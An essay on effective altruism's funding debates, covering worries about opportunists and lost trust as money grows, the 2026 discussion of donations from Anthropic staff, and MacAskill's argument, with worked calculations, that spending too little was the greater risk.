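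Kuhn based his argument on companies, drawing on conversations about the problem and on *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. Many large organisations become very bad at achieving their goals, and Kuhn thought the usual cause was managers who put their own careers first. Such managers win promotions more often because they spend their effort on winning them. They try to get rid of colleagues who care about the organisation's goals, since those colleagues are less predictable and might expose them. Senior people get most of their information from the managers directly below them, so a bad manager can hide the damage from the only person able to stop it.

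A friend told Kuhn about a case at a well-known company. Nearly everyone who worked with one group thought it was incompetent and blamed its manager. When the manager came up for promotion, several senior people from other groups signed a memo warning that the promotion would be a disaster. The company refused it at first but granted it in the next cycle, because the manager and some allies had misinformed the person who made the decision. Small organisations avoid this for a while, since information is harder to distort and there is less to take. Kuhn thought effective altruism was becoming large and rich enough to attract the same behaviour.

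Kuhn's direct evidence was only a little better than CitizenTen's. Several people had told him about others who said that you could get free things by saying the right few words. Someone with substantial funding from one or more very large donors had also admitted to him that the case for their project was tenuous at best by the donors' own standards, though Kuhn thought the project would do a lot of good if it succeeded. He could remember the community expelling only one grifter, after an investigation that took an enormous amount of time, and he worried that it would always be easier to pretend than to prove that someone else was pretending. He still thought more funding was probably great on balance.

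### Whether opportunists would keep rising

The first reply to Kuhn was that a grifter might win a starting grant but would need results to win another. In an invented example, if opportunists are half of the applicants and pass each review half as often as sincere people, they will be a third of those funded after one review, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. Kuhn's argument assumes that opportunists are the ones more likely to advance. If they are twice as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion, a group that starts with 5% opportunists will have 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether funders and managers reward results or the appearance of results at each stage.

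Repeated review also helps less if someone who fooled one grantmaker can fool the next in the same way. A reader asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had lost funding because of poor results, and received one named organisation and a mention of cases that were not public. This is weak evidence that repeated review works as a general safeguard, especially because longtermist results are hard to observe.

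The journalist Matthew Yglesias asked whether grift might be useful. If members of Congress back a pandemic-prevention bill only because they want effective altruist donations, the bill still passes. Larks answered that this was an ordinary purchase, like buying a pizza, where the customer needs the right toppings and has no reason to care about the cashier's motives. It would be grift if a politician made a speech to please the donors and then voted as before. Motives therefore matter to a funder mainly when it can't check what it is buying. The problem should be mild for malaria nets and serious for research whose value only a few specialists can judge.

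Other readers thought that colleagues and funders would notice blatant fraud. One thought grift might plausibly reach 25% of spending but not 100%, and added that a determined swindler could make more money elsewhere. Someone objected that a percentage of spending was the wrong measure, because donors who notice more grift stop trusting new organisations and so miss some of the best opportunities, including ones run by honest people.

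Several replies rejected the division into grifters and altruists. Almost nobody thinks of themselves as a grifter. Some people start out honest, have a project fail, misrepresent it slightly in the report, and find that this works. One commenter worried less about outsiders than that, out of ten sincere effective altruists, the one most willing to network would gain the most influence. Someone had jokingly told this commenter that a few weeks of socialising in Oxford would do more for their cause than writing on the forum. Kuhn's model therefore looks too simple, but his worry still applies. If everyone is somewhat tempted, rewards for self-promotion can change a group even if no impostors join, and there is nobody obvious to expel.

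Scarcity also encourages gaming. If a technology company hires only the best performers in its interviews, it may mostly hire people who found the questions in advance and rehearsed. A lower bar lets honest people get in without rehearsing. The same commenter had lived at CEEALAR, which housed effective altruists while they worked on their projects, and thought its mix of easy admission, very low pay and shared living would put off ambitious grifters. It might attract lazy ones, but they would do less harm, and it is harder to keep up a pretence in front of a housemate than a funder. So a funder that responds to Kuhn by making far fewer grants could reward the best-rehearsed applicants.

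Kuhn described how opportunists could take over through steps familiar from office life. He did not show that every step usually happens, or that nothing stops the process before the takeover is complete. But his critics assumed that funders would notice poor results, and the movement had little public record of funders doing so.

### Habryka on the loss of trust

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure and wrote the software behind the EA Forum, thought the original title of Kuhn's post misdescribed Kuhn's argument. The title said the biggest risk was grift, not "optics or epistemics". Habryka replied that grift is dangerous because it damages epistemics, the way a community forms its beliefs. He would not much mind a group that was half grifters if it did half as much work, but he expected it to do almost nothing. He argued that grifters benefit when nobody can tell who is doing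 real work, and that the honest half would end up badly misinformed too. Kuhn agreed and changed "epistemics" in the title to "motivated cognition".

Habryka had already written a memo about this for PalmCone, a private conference for people working on AI alignment and community building. He published it in May as *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community* (Habryka, 2022), warning that many of its details were probably wrong. He compared the movement to a start-up, whose founders learn to trust each other in the early years by spending long evenings talking. Once the company succeeds, it grows too fast for such conversations and must rely on the trust it has already built. Habryka thought the movement had just reached that point. He wrote that members could no longer be confident that a newcomer at its main conference the following year would share their goals and not simply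 want some of the money.

Habryka predicted that within five years, many of the movement's leaders would each have someone working full-time to win them over. These people would study a grantmaker's interests, write documents about that person, draw flowcharts that included their name and practise a pitch for parties. He said that most visible billionaires already have such people around them. Science has a milder version of this problem. Academics in competitive fields told him that a quarter to three quarters of their laboratories' lunch conversation was about impressing committees or finding the right job. Academics still do real research, so this comparison suggests serious harm more than collapse.

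Habryka feared that the movement would become a "market for lemons", an idea he later explained in *Paranoia* (Habryka, 2025). The phrase comes from the economist George Akerlof's paper on used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from defective ones, known as lemons, so they offer a price that reflects the average. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls. Buyers then offer less, more good cars leave the market, and in the extreme only lemons remain. For grants, the funders' falling trust would correspond to the falling price. As funders become suspicious, they demand more proof, and good applicants with other options stop applying. The comparison is imperfect, because someone devoted to a cause may put up with a lot of paperwork when nobody else will fund the work.

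Used-car buyers can normally pay a mechanic to inspect a car, which lets good cars sell for roughly their old price again. But this fails if the dishonest seller also owns the inspection business and the agency that certifies inspectors. Kuhn's bad managers are in that position because they supply the information that others would use to judge them. A movement whose grantmakers, advisers and grantees are often friends would find it hard to get an independent evaluation.

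In October 2022 a reader named Luise asked why this would be so damaging if the leaders stayed honest, since they could just make fewer grants. Habryka answered that cooperation is fragile even among sincere people. He said members who had happily accepted very low salaries now resented them, because colleagues who cared less about the cause earned much more. He had also seen people who valued honesty move to places that valued it less and quickly adopt the local standards. He expected some clever outsiders to seek important positions for their own ends, as they have in other movements and religions, but the changes he had seen were in existing members.

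Another reader, Sophia, worried that such memos could cause the loss they predicted, as a currency loses value when people expect it to. She thought this memo was useful on balance, but that grifters would have an easier time in a movement where people had stopped being open with each other. Habryka shared the worry and had no good solution. *Paranoia* describes how people who suspect deception can stop listening to whole groups of informants or start purging colleagues, and how innocent people suffer because disloyalty is so hard to prove. A careless purge can leave only "competent schemers" behind. Habryka still thinks these are often reasonable responses to a hostile environment, and concludes that people should avoid behavior that forces others into them.

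Habryka's own trust did not recover. He no longer posts on the EA Forum and recommends that others leave too. His best guess, according to his profile there, is that the movement as a whole is causing large harm, with no leadership or accountability to fix it.

In the 2022 memo, he thought, very tentatively, that growth was not worth the loss of trust. He had caught himself asking which plans could absorb a lot of money instead of which were most likely to succeed. He also warned that the movement's wealth was in effect borrowed. If donors saw people misusing it, they would take it back, and members would be surprised by how little of the pledged money they ever received. Most of the money was gone six months later, but because of the donor's conduct rather than the grantees'.

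### The return of the argument in 2025 and 2026

FTX's collapse ended the discussion before it was settled. jenn (2025) reopened it in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* in December 2025, when the Anthropic donations were expected, and quoted CitizenTen's warning at length. jenn agreed that more money for good charities was good, but worried about who would join the community because of it and who would leave. jenn thought the old problems had never gone away and that new money might make them much worse.

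One commenter thought the discussion premature. Anthropic might not go public soon, its employees might not give to the movement's own projects, and if they did, people could deal with the consequences then. The commenter added that most large donors had managed their own giving and that few would hand out money as chaotically as Bankman-Fried. The commenter offered to bet $10 that three things would not all happen by the end of 2026: Anthropic trading publicly at a value above $200 billion, its staff giving over $100 million in new money to funds run by effective altruists, and readers or judges agreeing that discussing it early had helped.

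Anthropic met the first condition easily. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stressed that the founders' pledge is not binding. The commenter may therefore win the bet because of timing, without having been right about where the money goes.

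Another commenter who replied to jenn was less worried about students faking an interest to get a free trip than about organisations avoiding upsetting donors with a large stake in an AI company. For example, members might stop writing in favour of pausing AI development, and grantmakers might stop recommending such work, without any donor asking them to. The commenter proposed that organisations disclose and cap the share of their budget that comes from such donors, and that other donors pay for criticism of AI work. Checking applicants' motives would not address this problem, since everyone involved could be sincere.

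A third commenter explained that opportunists are hard to avoid because the best opportunities are often new projects by unknown people in neglected areas, which are also the hardest to evaluate and the easiest to fake. The commenter suggested asking for "proof of novel work", such as an original analysis or a useful side project that nobody else was doing. This would stop people who know only the right words, but it would also favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid first. A written analysis is also weaker evidence now that AI can produce a passable one in minutes.

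By May 2026 the warnings had become more frequent. *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026) questioned whether it was wise to publicise forecasts of tens of billions of dollars in new giving, given the people they might attract. A reply expressed the same alarm about the movement's culture but called the word "vultures" insulting to people who were rationally looking for funding. It argued for much more investment in grantmaking to maintain standards of scrutiny.

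The same month, abrahamrowe (2026) wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* of having once trusted strangers in the movement more than anyone else, but now regularly meeting people who seemed to want introductions to richer and more powerful friends. abrahamrowe added that many acquaintances were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic staff than working out how to do good. James Özden, who has worked at a foundation, replied that more organisations seemed to be "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding, and that he was sad to find himself questioning people's motives.

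These two accounts are better evidence than the rumours of 2022 because both writers described people they had dealt with. But they still depend on guesses about motive, and others disagreed. One reply to abrahamrowe said that people might have different views about what does the most good, and that nostalgia could explain some of the unease. Another pointed out that probably thousands of well-qualified effective altruists still could not get a job in the movement, which suggests that using the right vocabulary was not enough to get paid.

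### Pitching to donors directly or going through funds

Much of the 2026 argument was about how charities should approach the new donors. ElliotTep (2026), in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, described what happens when hundreds of organisations each contact the same few dozen people. A single message does little harm and might win a large gift, so every organisation has a reason to send one. But when they all do, they have to hire fundraisers to compete with each other, and the donors, who may already work 60 to 80 hours a week, get more requests than they can read.

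ElliotTep thought dishonesty worked the same way. A charity might present a chicken welfare project as a climate project because the donor cares about climate, or ask for advice when it wants money. The charity gains, but the donor becomes warier of every other applicant. Since Anthropic employees may give for many years, dishonesty now could also cost the movement later gifts. ElliotTep advised charities to apply to established funds, be open about what they want, and contact Anthropic staff only if the staff ask for pitches. Most of the employees ElliotTep had talked to would rather find a fund manager they trusted than judge charities themselves.

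Donors' reported experiences support part of this objection. In July, Lewars (2026) wrote in *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* that employees of leading AI companies had told him they received up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, some of whom seemed to have guessed the employees' addresses. When someone in a chat group asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees, every member, including Lewars, promoted a project, and many of the projects did not fit the request. He advised charities to become "legibly excellent" instead, by earning good ratings from evaluators the donors already trust.

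The main objection to sending all the money through the existing funds was that a few dozen people would control most of it. In a reply to ElliotTep, abrahamrowe argued that the people running those funds think too much alike, and that relying on them alone would mean much less grift but also less experimentation and less risk. abrahamrowe thought one of the Future Fund's best ideas had been to give people called regrantors a budget for making grants on their own judgement, which opened up funding to projects that the usual grantmakers would have missed. Another commenter, who had nearly received such a grant, also liked the idea but guessed that it wasted a lot of money.

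The people recommending funds also had something to gain. ElliotTep worked for Senterra Funders, which steers Anthropic donors towards animal welfare funds, and disclosed this in the post. NickLaing, who works in global health in Uganda, still found the conflict of interest significant, and noted that thousands of funds could pester the donors just as charities did. ElliotTep replied that far fewer funds than charities were making pitches, and that they were trying to coordinate. Lewars runs a fund and an advisory firm, and admitted that it was "at best convenient" for an intermediary to recommend intermediaries. SiobhanBall told him that she had raised money from strangers, and that his advice amounted to telling outsiders to impress the gatekeepers and hope.

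Mass emailing still mainly wastes donors' time, but these objections show a drawback of relying on reputation instead. Like the employers on Freelancer.com who turned to work histories, donors who rely on trusted evaluators will avoid many impostors but miss some good newcomers, which is close to the retreat from risk that CitizenTen warned against. Several participants therefore wanted more funds with different views, or funding circles in which donors assess projects together. NickLaing liked funding circles but was nervous about some of the new funds, whose managers had little experience, might soon be giving away tens of millions of dollars, and would answer to almost nobody.

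## The case that spending too little was the greater risk

Habryka also posted his memo on trust as a comment under *EA and the current funding situation*, the post in which William MacAskill made the fullest case for spending more. Habryka complained that MacAskill had mostly left out what Habryka saw as the biggest danger, that the money would attract and encourage deception. MacAskill had discussed several other dangers but did not think any of them was the most likely way for the movement to fail.

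MacAskill distinguished harms of commission, such as funding a wasteful project or one that backfires, from harms of omission, such as failing to do something very valuable. He expected the movement to fail mainly by omission, by thinking too small and never turning its wealth into results. He recommended "judicious ambition", which meant attempting very large projects while guarding against the harms critics had described. He considered the slogan "Move fast and don't break things" but rejected it because a project that will eventually grow huge may first need years of small trials.

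### Why MacAskill expected omission

People criticise organisations that work badly, but hardly anyone criticises a person for an organisation they never founded. MacAskill gave the example of his own 2012 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Nobody would have berated him for not giving the talk. Someone who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason not to attempt a project, even one that would probably do good.

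Later events weakened that example. Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT at the time and became the best-known person to earn to give. In May 2022 he seemed like a benefit that a more cautious movement would have missed. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud, and by then many people blamed the movement for encouraging and celebrating him. 80,000 Hours announced in May 2023 that it had updated its advice after FTX's collapse. MacAskill was still right that people notice bad acts more easily than missed chances, but some bad acts also do more damage than a missed chance would.

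The asymmetry is also weaker for funders than for founders, because people can see a donor's unspent fortune and can blame the donor for it, but they don't notice someone who never starts a charity. Arepo, a commenter on *EA and the current funding situation*, thought that holding large sums without spending them looked at least as bad as spending too freely, and recalled complaints that the movement's own funds paid out too rarely.

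Businesses partly solve the founders' problem with money. Venture capitalists want entrepreneurs to take big risks, so successful entrepreneurs become extremely rich. MacAskill thought a successful charitable project might be worth far more to the world than Uber, but its founders would earn much less than Uber's founders. He accepted that the satisfaction of doing good would partly make up for this.

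MacAskill also thought that giving money away well on a large scale was very hard. It would take hundreds or thousands of people, many doing management work that few enjoy. This surprised several commenters who loved management and were looking for such jobs. His main evidence was the Gates Foundation, which gave away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation. He put the wealth behind it at $316 billion, up from an inflation-adjusted $100 billion in 2000. At a 5% return, that would earn almost $16 billion a year, far more than the foundation was spending. To spend it all within 50 years, roughly as its founders intended, the foundation would have to give away more than $17 billion a year.

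The comparison is a little unfair because about $120 billion of the later total was Warren Buffett's wealth, which he did not pledge until 2006, so slow giving explains only part of the growth. The totals also don't show whether the foundation could not find enough good grants or preferred to wait. But they show that a fortune can grow faster than even the largest and best-staffed givers give it away.

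MacAskill's last reason was that the movement had been too sceptical before. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income, was one of its first organisations. Toby Ord, who co-founded it, estimated early on that each new pledge would bring in donations worth about $70,000, and MacAskill remembered arguing with people who found this too optimistic. By 2022 there were about 7,000 members. If Bankman-Fried gave away his fortune and the rest gave nothing, MacAskill calculated, each pledge had really been worth about $2 million, 30 times Ord's estimate. (Dividing $24 billion by 7,000 gives even more, about $3.4 million.)

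Applied to the Future Fund's $160 million in commitments, the same method now gives about $23,000 for each of the 7,000 members, a third of the estimate that sceptics had found too high. This ignores Bankman-Fried's other gifts and everything the other members gave, so it is not a fair value for a pledge either. But it shows how much the $2 million depended on Bankman-Fried's paper wealth.

MacAskill concluded from the pledges that when most of the value comes from very rare successes, the average result so far will probably be too low, because the rare success has probably not happened yet. Suppose each recruit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving $1 million and otherwise gives nothing. The true average is $1,000, but there is a 90% chance that the first 100 recruits give nothing at all. If one of them does give $1 million, the average so far is $10,000, ten times too high. MacAskill's conclusion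 therefore applied to the years before Bankman-Fried became rich. By May 2022 the movement's record included its rarest success, so it could easily have overstated the true average.

MacAskill also thought that members consulted each other so much that they had become too cautious. He described the opposite of Rosenfeld's unilateralist's curse, a "bureaucrat's curse" in which everyone has a veto, so the most pessimistic person decides. He had seen people feel it was irresponsible to go ahead after one strong objection, even when going ahead was the right choice. Linch pointed out that the two curses are formally the same problem, since one person acting alone can block a good plan as well as carry out a bad one. MacAskill's solution to both was to follow the median opinion.

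MacAskill wrote that the most cost-effective projects had become less valuable compared with projects that could absorb a lot of money. Joel McGuire replied that a movement that stops prioritising cost-effectiveness is no longer practising effective altruism, and suggested that MacAskill must have meant that the best project depends on how much a donor has to spend. If one project does 10 units of good per dollar but can use only $1 million, and another does 3 units per dollar and can use $100 million, a donor with $1 million should choose the small project. A donor who has $100 million and can pick only one should choose the large project, which will do 300 million units of good instead of 10 million. Both donors are choosing the project that does the most good with the money they have.

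FTX's collapse does not seem to have changed MacAskill's general view. In the later *New interview with Will MacAskill*, he still said that people "systematically aren't ambitious enough", this time about earning to give.

### The harms MacAskill conceded

MacAskill accepted many of the critics' worries and offered a remedy for each.

| What could go wrong | What MacAskill recommended |
|---|---|
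| Spending looks extravagant and puts off people with moral motives | Talk about money seriously, avoid luxury, especially on campuses, and celebrate people who make large sacrifices |
| People come to believe whatever wins grants | Have more funders with different views, and do more research that challenges popular opinions |
| People who heard that money was plentiful resent being turned down | Make clear that the bar is high and that funders will get many decisions wrong |
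| Mediocre projects survive because money is easy to get | Close weaker projects, and praise people who close their own |
| A well-meant project does serious harm | Consult others with similar aims, follow the median opinion and respond to feedback |

He thought most of the extravagance consisted of mistakes people could easily stop making, such as flippant jokes about money. Some of the spending only looked extravagant. One organisation held a conference at a very grand venue that was comparatively cheap because a charitable foundation owned it, and people still complained. Looking frugal can therefore mean spending more. Signs of frugality can also mislead. MacAskill thought it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan and drove a Corolla, but these habits turned out to reveal little about his honesty.

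MacAskill guessed that deference to clever people harmed people's thinking even more than money did. In reply, Jonas Vollmer, the Atlas co-founder, described a subtler danger. Before there was much funding, a person might choose a problem to work on after thinking very carefully. Once funding was plentiful, the same person might look first at what funders supported, agree with them and choose the same problem, without anyone having checked the reasons as thoroughly. More funders and more published criticism would help only if people took the time to use them.

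One example of the resentment came from Ivy Mazzola, an organiser whom the EA Infrastructure Fund had just refused a full-time salary to build a group in Austin. Mazzola concluded that funders did not really believe in community building. Max Daniel, who chaired the fund, answered that it would be excited to receive such applications. It had paid full-time organisers in several other countries, but he could remember only three other applications to run city groups in the United States. Mazzola then accepted that this conclusion was probably wrong. Daniel's answer fits MacAskill's argument, since it suggests that some worthwhile projects went unfunded because nobody proposed them.

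MacAskill cited No Lean Season, a promising development charity, to show that closing a project could be admirable. A randomised trial found that its programme worked less well than its staff had hoped, and they also had to end their relationship with a partner organisation. They shut the charity down and published their reasons. Closing weak projects is easiest in fields where trials can identify them. A group that recruits students to work on AI risk is much less likely to get clear evidence that it should close.

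MacAskill took the risk of active harm seriously in principle. The worst that normally happens to someone only trying to make money is bankruptcy, he wrote, whereas someone trying to do good can do almost unlimited harm. But he thought the movement managed this risk well because its funders consulted each other and behaved cautiously. A commenter called guyi objected that companies do enormous harm too, and that a movement that encourages people to earn to give should count the harm they do while earning. Linch replied that MacAskill had only meant that bankruptcy is the worst outcome by a profit-seeker's own standards. That was a fair reading, but guyi had still found a gap, because MacAskill's list covers harm from giving money away, and the disaster six months later arose from how a donor made it. Guyi's examples, though, were Facebook's effects on politics and cryptocurrency's carbon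 emissions, not fraud.

### A $200 retreat and a $100 million donor

MacAskill also supported his case with three calculations. The simplest weighs the $200 cost of sending someone to an introductory retreat against a single benefit, the chance that the guest takes up earning to give and eventually donates $100 million. The $200 pays for itself if that chance is better than 1 in 500,000, and MacAskill believed that the real chance was "orders of magnitude larger".

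Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor, pointed out that $200 was very low, because housing alone would cost about that much before travel and the organisers' time. But a more realistic price still does not prove the critics right. At $1,000 a place, the break-even chance is 1 in 100,000. It rises to about 1 in 38,000 if the donation arrives 20 years later and the funder could have earned 5% a year, and rises further to about 1 in 19,000 if half of such donors would have given anyway. MacAskill knew of one billionaire unconnected with FTX who was earning to give, and of several other people on track to give hundreds of millions of dollars. A movement with some thousands of committed members had therefore already produced a few such donors. Retreat guests are less committed than members, and a retreat is only one of many influences on them, but the chance that a guest becomes such a donor could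 plausibly still be high enough.

But almost any price passes this test. A place costing $20,000 would break even if the guest had a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a $100 million donor, and a determined organiser could defend that estimate too. To set a budget, organisers need to know what the extra money adds. Spending $1,000 on a place instead of $200 is worthwhile only if the better retreat increases that chance by at least 1 in 125,000, and nobody had evidence precise enough to show a difference that small.

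MacAskill did say that organisers should choose a cheaper option if it would achieve the same result. Peter Wallich, commenting on *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, had seen people forget this. Someone once offered to spend about $140 of the movement's money on two long Uber rides to meet him. The meeting turned out to be half an hour of set questions, which worked perfectly well on Zoom. Wallich argued that even if the answers were worth $140, there was no reason to pay that much for them, just as water is worth a great deal to a thirsty person but costs almost nothing from a tap. He suggested spending one to five minutes on a rough calculation and a search for alternatives before any large purchase.

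The calculation also leaves out the people whom spending repels. If a luxurious retreat lowers an equally promising student's chance of becoming a $100 million donor by 1 in 500,000, that loss is worth $200 and cancels the gain. Because the case for the retreat depends on a very small chance of benefit, an equally small chance of harm matters just as much. MacAskill acknowledged that excessive spending could backfire, and wrote that missed opportunities should worry people more than wasted money "if we put the risk of harm to one side". His arithmetic therefore supports the claim that waste is a small problem, but it can't settle the dispute with Rosenfeld, who was mainly worried about harm.

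### One success in a hundred grants

The second calculation concerns hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes can outweigh the failures. In the example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, spending $10 million in total. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's last-dollar spending, meaning the least cost-effective grants it still makes. Moving $100 million from those grants to the project does as much good as adding $20 million to them, which is twice what the funder spent on the original 100 grants.

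The result depends heavily on the success rate. The grants break even if 1 in 200 succeeds, because each grant costs $100,000 and each success yields $20 million.

| Success rate | Cost of 100 grants | Expected gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $10 million | $40 million | $30 million gained |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million gained |
| 1 in 200 | $10 million | $10 million | Break-even |
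| 1 in 400 | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million lost |

MacAskill's programme can therefore still be worthwhile if the quality of its applicants falls, but only up to a point. Suppose that sincere grantees succeed 1 time in 100 and opportunists never do. If a third of the grants go to opportunists, the success rate falls to 1 in 150 and the programme still gains about $3 million. If half go to opportunists, it gains nothing. If nearly all do, as Ben Kuhn predicted, it loses almost $10 million. Someone who expects easy money to attract many opportunists can accept all of MacAskill's reasoning and still want stricter grantmaking.

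Other assumptions matter just as much. If the successful project is only 10% better than last-dollar spending, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 100, and the programme in the example gains nothing. The same happens if there is an even chance that the $100 million will disappear before the funder can use it. The Future Fund's money did disappear before the fund could expand its successful grantees, though they might have found other funders.

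The example also assumes that the funder can recognise a success. MacAskill argued that it is much easier to judge a project after someone has tried it, which is true of a programme to distribute mosquito nets. But if a useless trial looks promising, the funder might put $100 million into a project that does 20% less good per dollar than its ordinary grants. That mistake loses $20 million worth of good, which offsets the gain from one genuine success. Longtermist funders have the most reason to worry about this because they rarely see final results.

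In a footnote, MacAskill said he was assuming that nobody can tell in advance which grant will succeed. This explains why he thought extensive desk research had become less useful. But if reviewers could reject half of the 100 proposals without losing the successful one, they would save $5 million, so it would be worth spending up to $50,000 per proposal to identify that half. The case for making many grants quickly is therefore stronger when success is harder to predict.

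*EA is constrained by the following formula*, which appeared as FTX was collapsing, tentatively recommended cheaper projects and more prizes for finished work. In MacAskill's example, halving each grant to $50,000 lowers the break-even success rate to 1 in 400, if the smaller sum still pays for a proper test. A prize moves the risk of failure to the researcher, who may know better than the funder how likely the project is to succeed. But researchers without savings cannot afford to work first and wait for a prize.

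### The return on outreach

MacAskill estimated that the movement's past outreach had cost about $200 million and generated more than $30 billion in potential funding, a return of 150 to 1. He took this as a strong reason to spend more on community building, and added that money was perhaps not even most of what outreach had achieved.

Nearly all of the $30 billion can be traced to FTX, with $24 billion belonging to Bankman-Fried and $5.9 billion to Gary Wang. MacAskill knew this was unusual, and wrote in a footnote that even readers who doubted outreach could produce another FTX should expect a ratio "much higher than 10:1". A ratio of 10:1 would have required $2 billion from other donors. That was plausible, since they included one billionaire and several people expected to give hundreds of millions, but he did not show how he reached the ratio. The $2 billion is also only a fifteenth of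 the $30 billion in the main text.

On the day the post appeared, a commenter, keith_wynroe, questioned the FTX figures, which seemed to rest on the price investors had paid for a stake in the company in January. Since then, shares in Coinbase, a similar, publicly traded exchange, had lost about 62% of their value. If FTX's founders had lost the same proportion, the ratio would have been about 57 to 1. In November, when FTX was failing, another reader wrote that the comment had aged very well. If FTX's contribution includes only the $160 million that the Future Fund committed, it comes to 80 cents for each dollar of outreach.

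Another commenter, Finngoeslong, objected that people who look for good charities might well have given generously without effective altruism, and that charities often raise money at each other's expense. Kaufman thought that without a community that treated serious giving as normal, he would probably have put himself and his family first as he got older. Benjamin Todd added that accounting for what donors would have given anyway might reduce the estimated return only slightly. If the movement's charities do ten times as much good per dollar as the ones donors would otherwise have chosen, subtracting the value of that other giving lowers a return of 10 to 1 to 9 to 1. If they do only twice as much good, the return falls to 5 to 1. Todd thought a tenfold difference was plausible but admitted that it was a big question.

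Even a correct average would not show what the next dollar of outreach would achieve. Early spending reached people who had never heard of effective altruism, including a future billionaire, while a later dollar might buy a better dinner for students who had already joined. Outreach could still easily be worthwhile at the lower ratio, but that ratio doesn't help much in choosing between a modest retreat and an expensive one.

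### Paying to save time

MacAskill's advice to be ambitious included buying time whenever possible. The argument is strongest for people who do scarce work. If a researcher's hour is worth $100 to the cause and a taxi saves an hour for $30, taking the bus wastes $70. Vollmer distrusted frugal options because they lose hours in this way, for example to cooking. But he saw no reason to pay for a nicer hotel room unless it helped someone work, for example with much better Wi-Fi.

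Linch agreed. Linch had skipped events because the bus would take four hours, without considering an Uber, and had made this mistake more often than comparing the two and wrongly choosing the bus. After getting used to putting a price on time, Linch began to notice more options, such as hiring cleaners and flying to conferences. Another commenter, Garrison, had bought a dishwasher for about $1,000 that saved around 45 minutes a day. Over one year, that comes to about 270 hours at less than $4 each, which is worth paying for almost anyone with useful work to do.

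The organisers whom Trevor Levin criticised had stretched this reasoning from a $10 saving on food to savings of thousands of dollars. For example, four organisers who talked for half an hour to save $10 would save $5 per hour of work, while one who spent three hours finding cheaper rooms and saved $3,000 would save $1,000 per hour. Someone whose time is worth $50 an hour should skip the discussion about food but look for cheaper rooms. Levin recommended choosing a figure for one's time and sticking to it, even when it leads to the unflattering conclusion that one should do the tedious work.

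People can overestimate the value of their time for several reasons. A commenter called Imma pointed out that saving money is often unpleasant, which makes "my time is too valuable" a convenient excuse, and that people get used to luxuries they may later have to give up. It is also easy to count hours that nobody would have spent working. Linch once calculated that a party of 30 people whose time was worth $100 an hour each used $50 of time a minute. Aleks_K objected that most of the guests would otherwise have been relaxing somewhere else. Linch agreed it was reasonable to assume that perhaps 30% of the time would have gone to productive work, which lowered the estimate to $15 a minute.

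Whether an expense is worthwhile also varies from person to person, as an exchange about business-class flights showed. Aaron Mayer thought that extra legroom was not worth two or three times the fare. Buck, who can sleep in a lie-flat seat but not an ordinary one, replied that only the differences in price and value mattered, not the ratio. Owen Cotton-Barratt has chronic fatigue and could lose more than a day of work after a long flight, but he had mostly paid for the better seat himself because he felt awkward about expensing it. If the seat costs an extra $1,500 and saves an eight-hour working day, it is worth buying for someone whose time is worth $200 an hour but not for someone whose time is worth $50.

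Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, doubted that money could always be traded for time. He had seen groups organise retreats with less than two weeks' notice for no clear reason. They paid more for flights and hotels, but the bigger problem was that nobody had time to prepare, which made the events worse. Money can also relieve a problem temporarily when an organisation would do better to fix the cause before it grows. Gleave noted that Amazon includes frugality among its leadership principles. Evan Hubinger answered that Google was famous for the opposite, making many large and expensive bets. Gleave thought a company could make ambitious bets and still carry them out economically, and that the movement would need this skill for the projects its ambitious members wanted. A small group working on the right problem can waste money and still do a lot of good, but a project that spends billions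 of dollars and employs many people will probably fail if it is wasteful.

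## Was money really more plentiful than good uses for it?

MacAskill's case for ambition assumed that the movement had more money than it could find good uses for. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had helped spread that idea. In July 2021, *Is effective altruism growing?* (Todd, 2021) compared the money committed to the movement with the number of people in it and concluded that funding had well outpaced people.

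### Todd's comparison of money and people

Todd put the committed money at about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015. Around $39 billion of it belonged to Moskovitz, Tuna and the founders of FTX, so the total depended mostly on estimates of their net worth. He estimated that the movement had 7,400 active members, adding 14% for a year's growth to the research group Rethink Priorities' survey-based estimate of 6,500 in 2019. The committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while membership had recently grown by 10% to 20% a year. Yet donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, around 1% of what they had committed.

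Todd warned that he had estimated most of these figures off the top of his head and had not checked them with the donors. In a later talk, *What does the growth of EA mean for our priorities*, he said the figures could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

He illustrated the overhang with partly invented numbers, assuming that donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. The first two rows below are his. The third applies his method to late 2022, using figures from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). That paper gives $8.2 billion for Moskovitz, from Forbes that October, and $7.1 billion for the smaller donors, from Todd.

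| | Capital | Yearly income at 2% | Cost of employing 30% of members | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | $1 billion | $225 million | $775 million |
| Late 2022, without FTX | $15.3 billion | $306 million | $225 million | $81 million |

FTX was only one reason for the fall. Moskovitz's fortune had also shrunk from nearly $21 billion to $8.2 billion as technology shares dropped. Whether any surplus remains depends on the assumed cost per person. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary. If that means $200,000 per person, the 2021 surplus is still $550 million, but by late 2022 there is a shortfall of $144 million.

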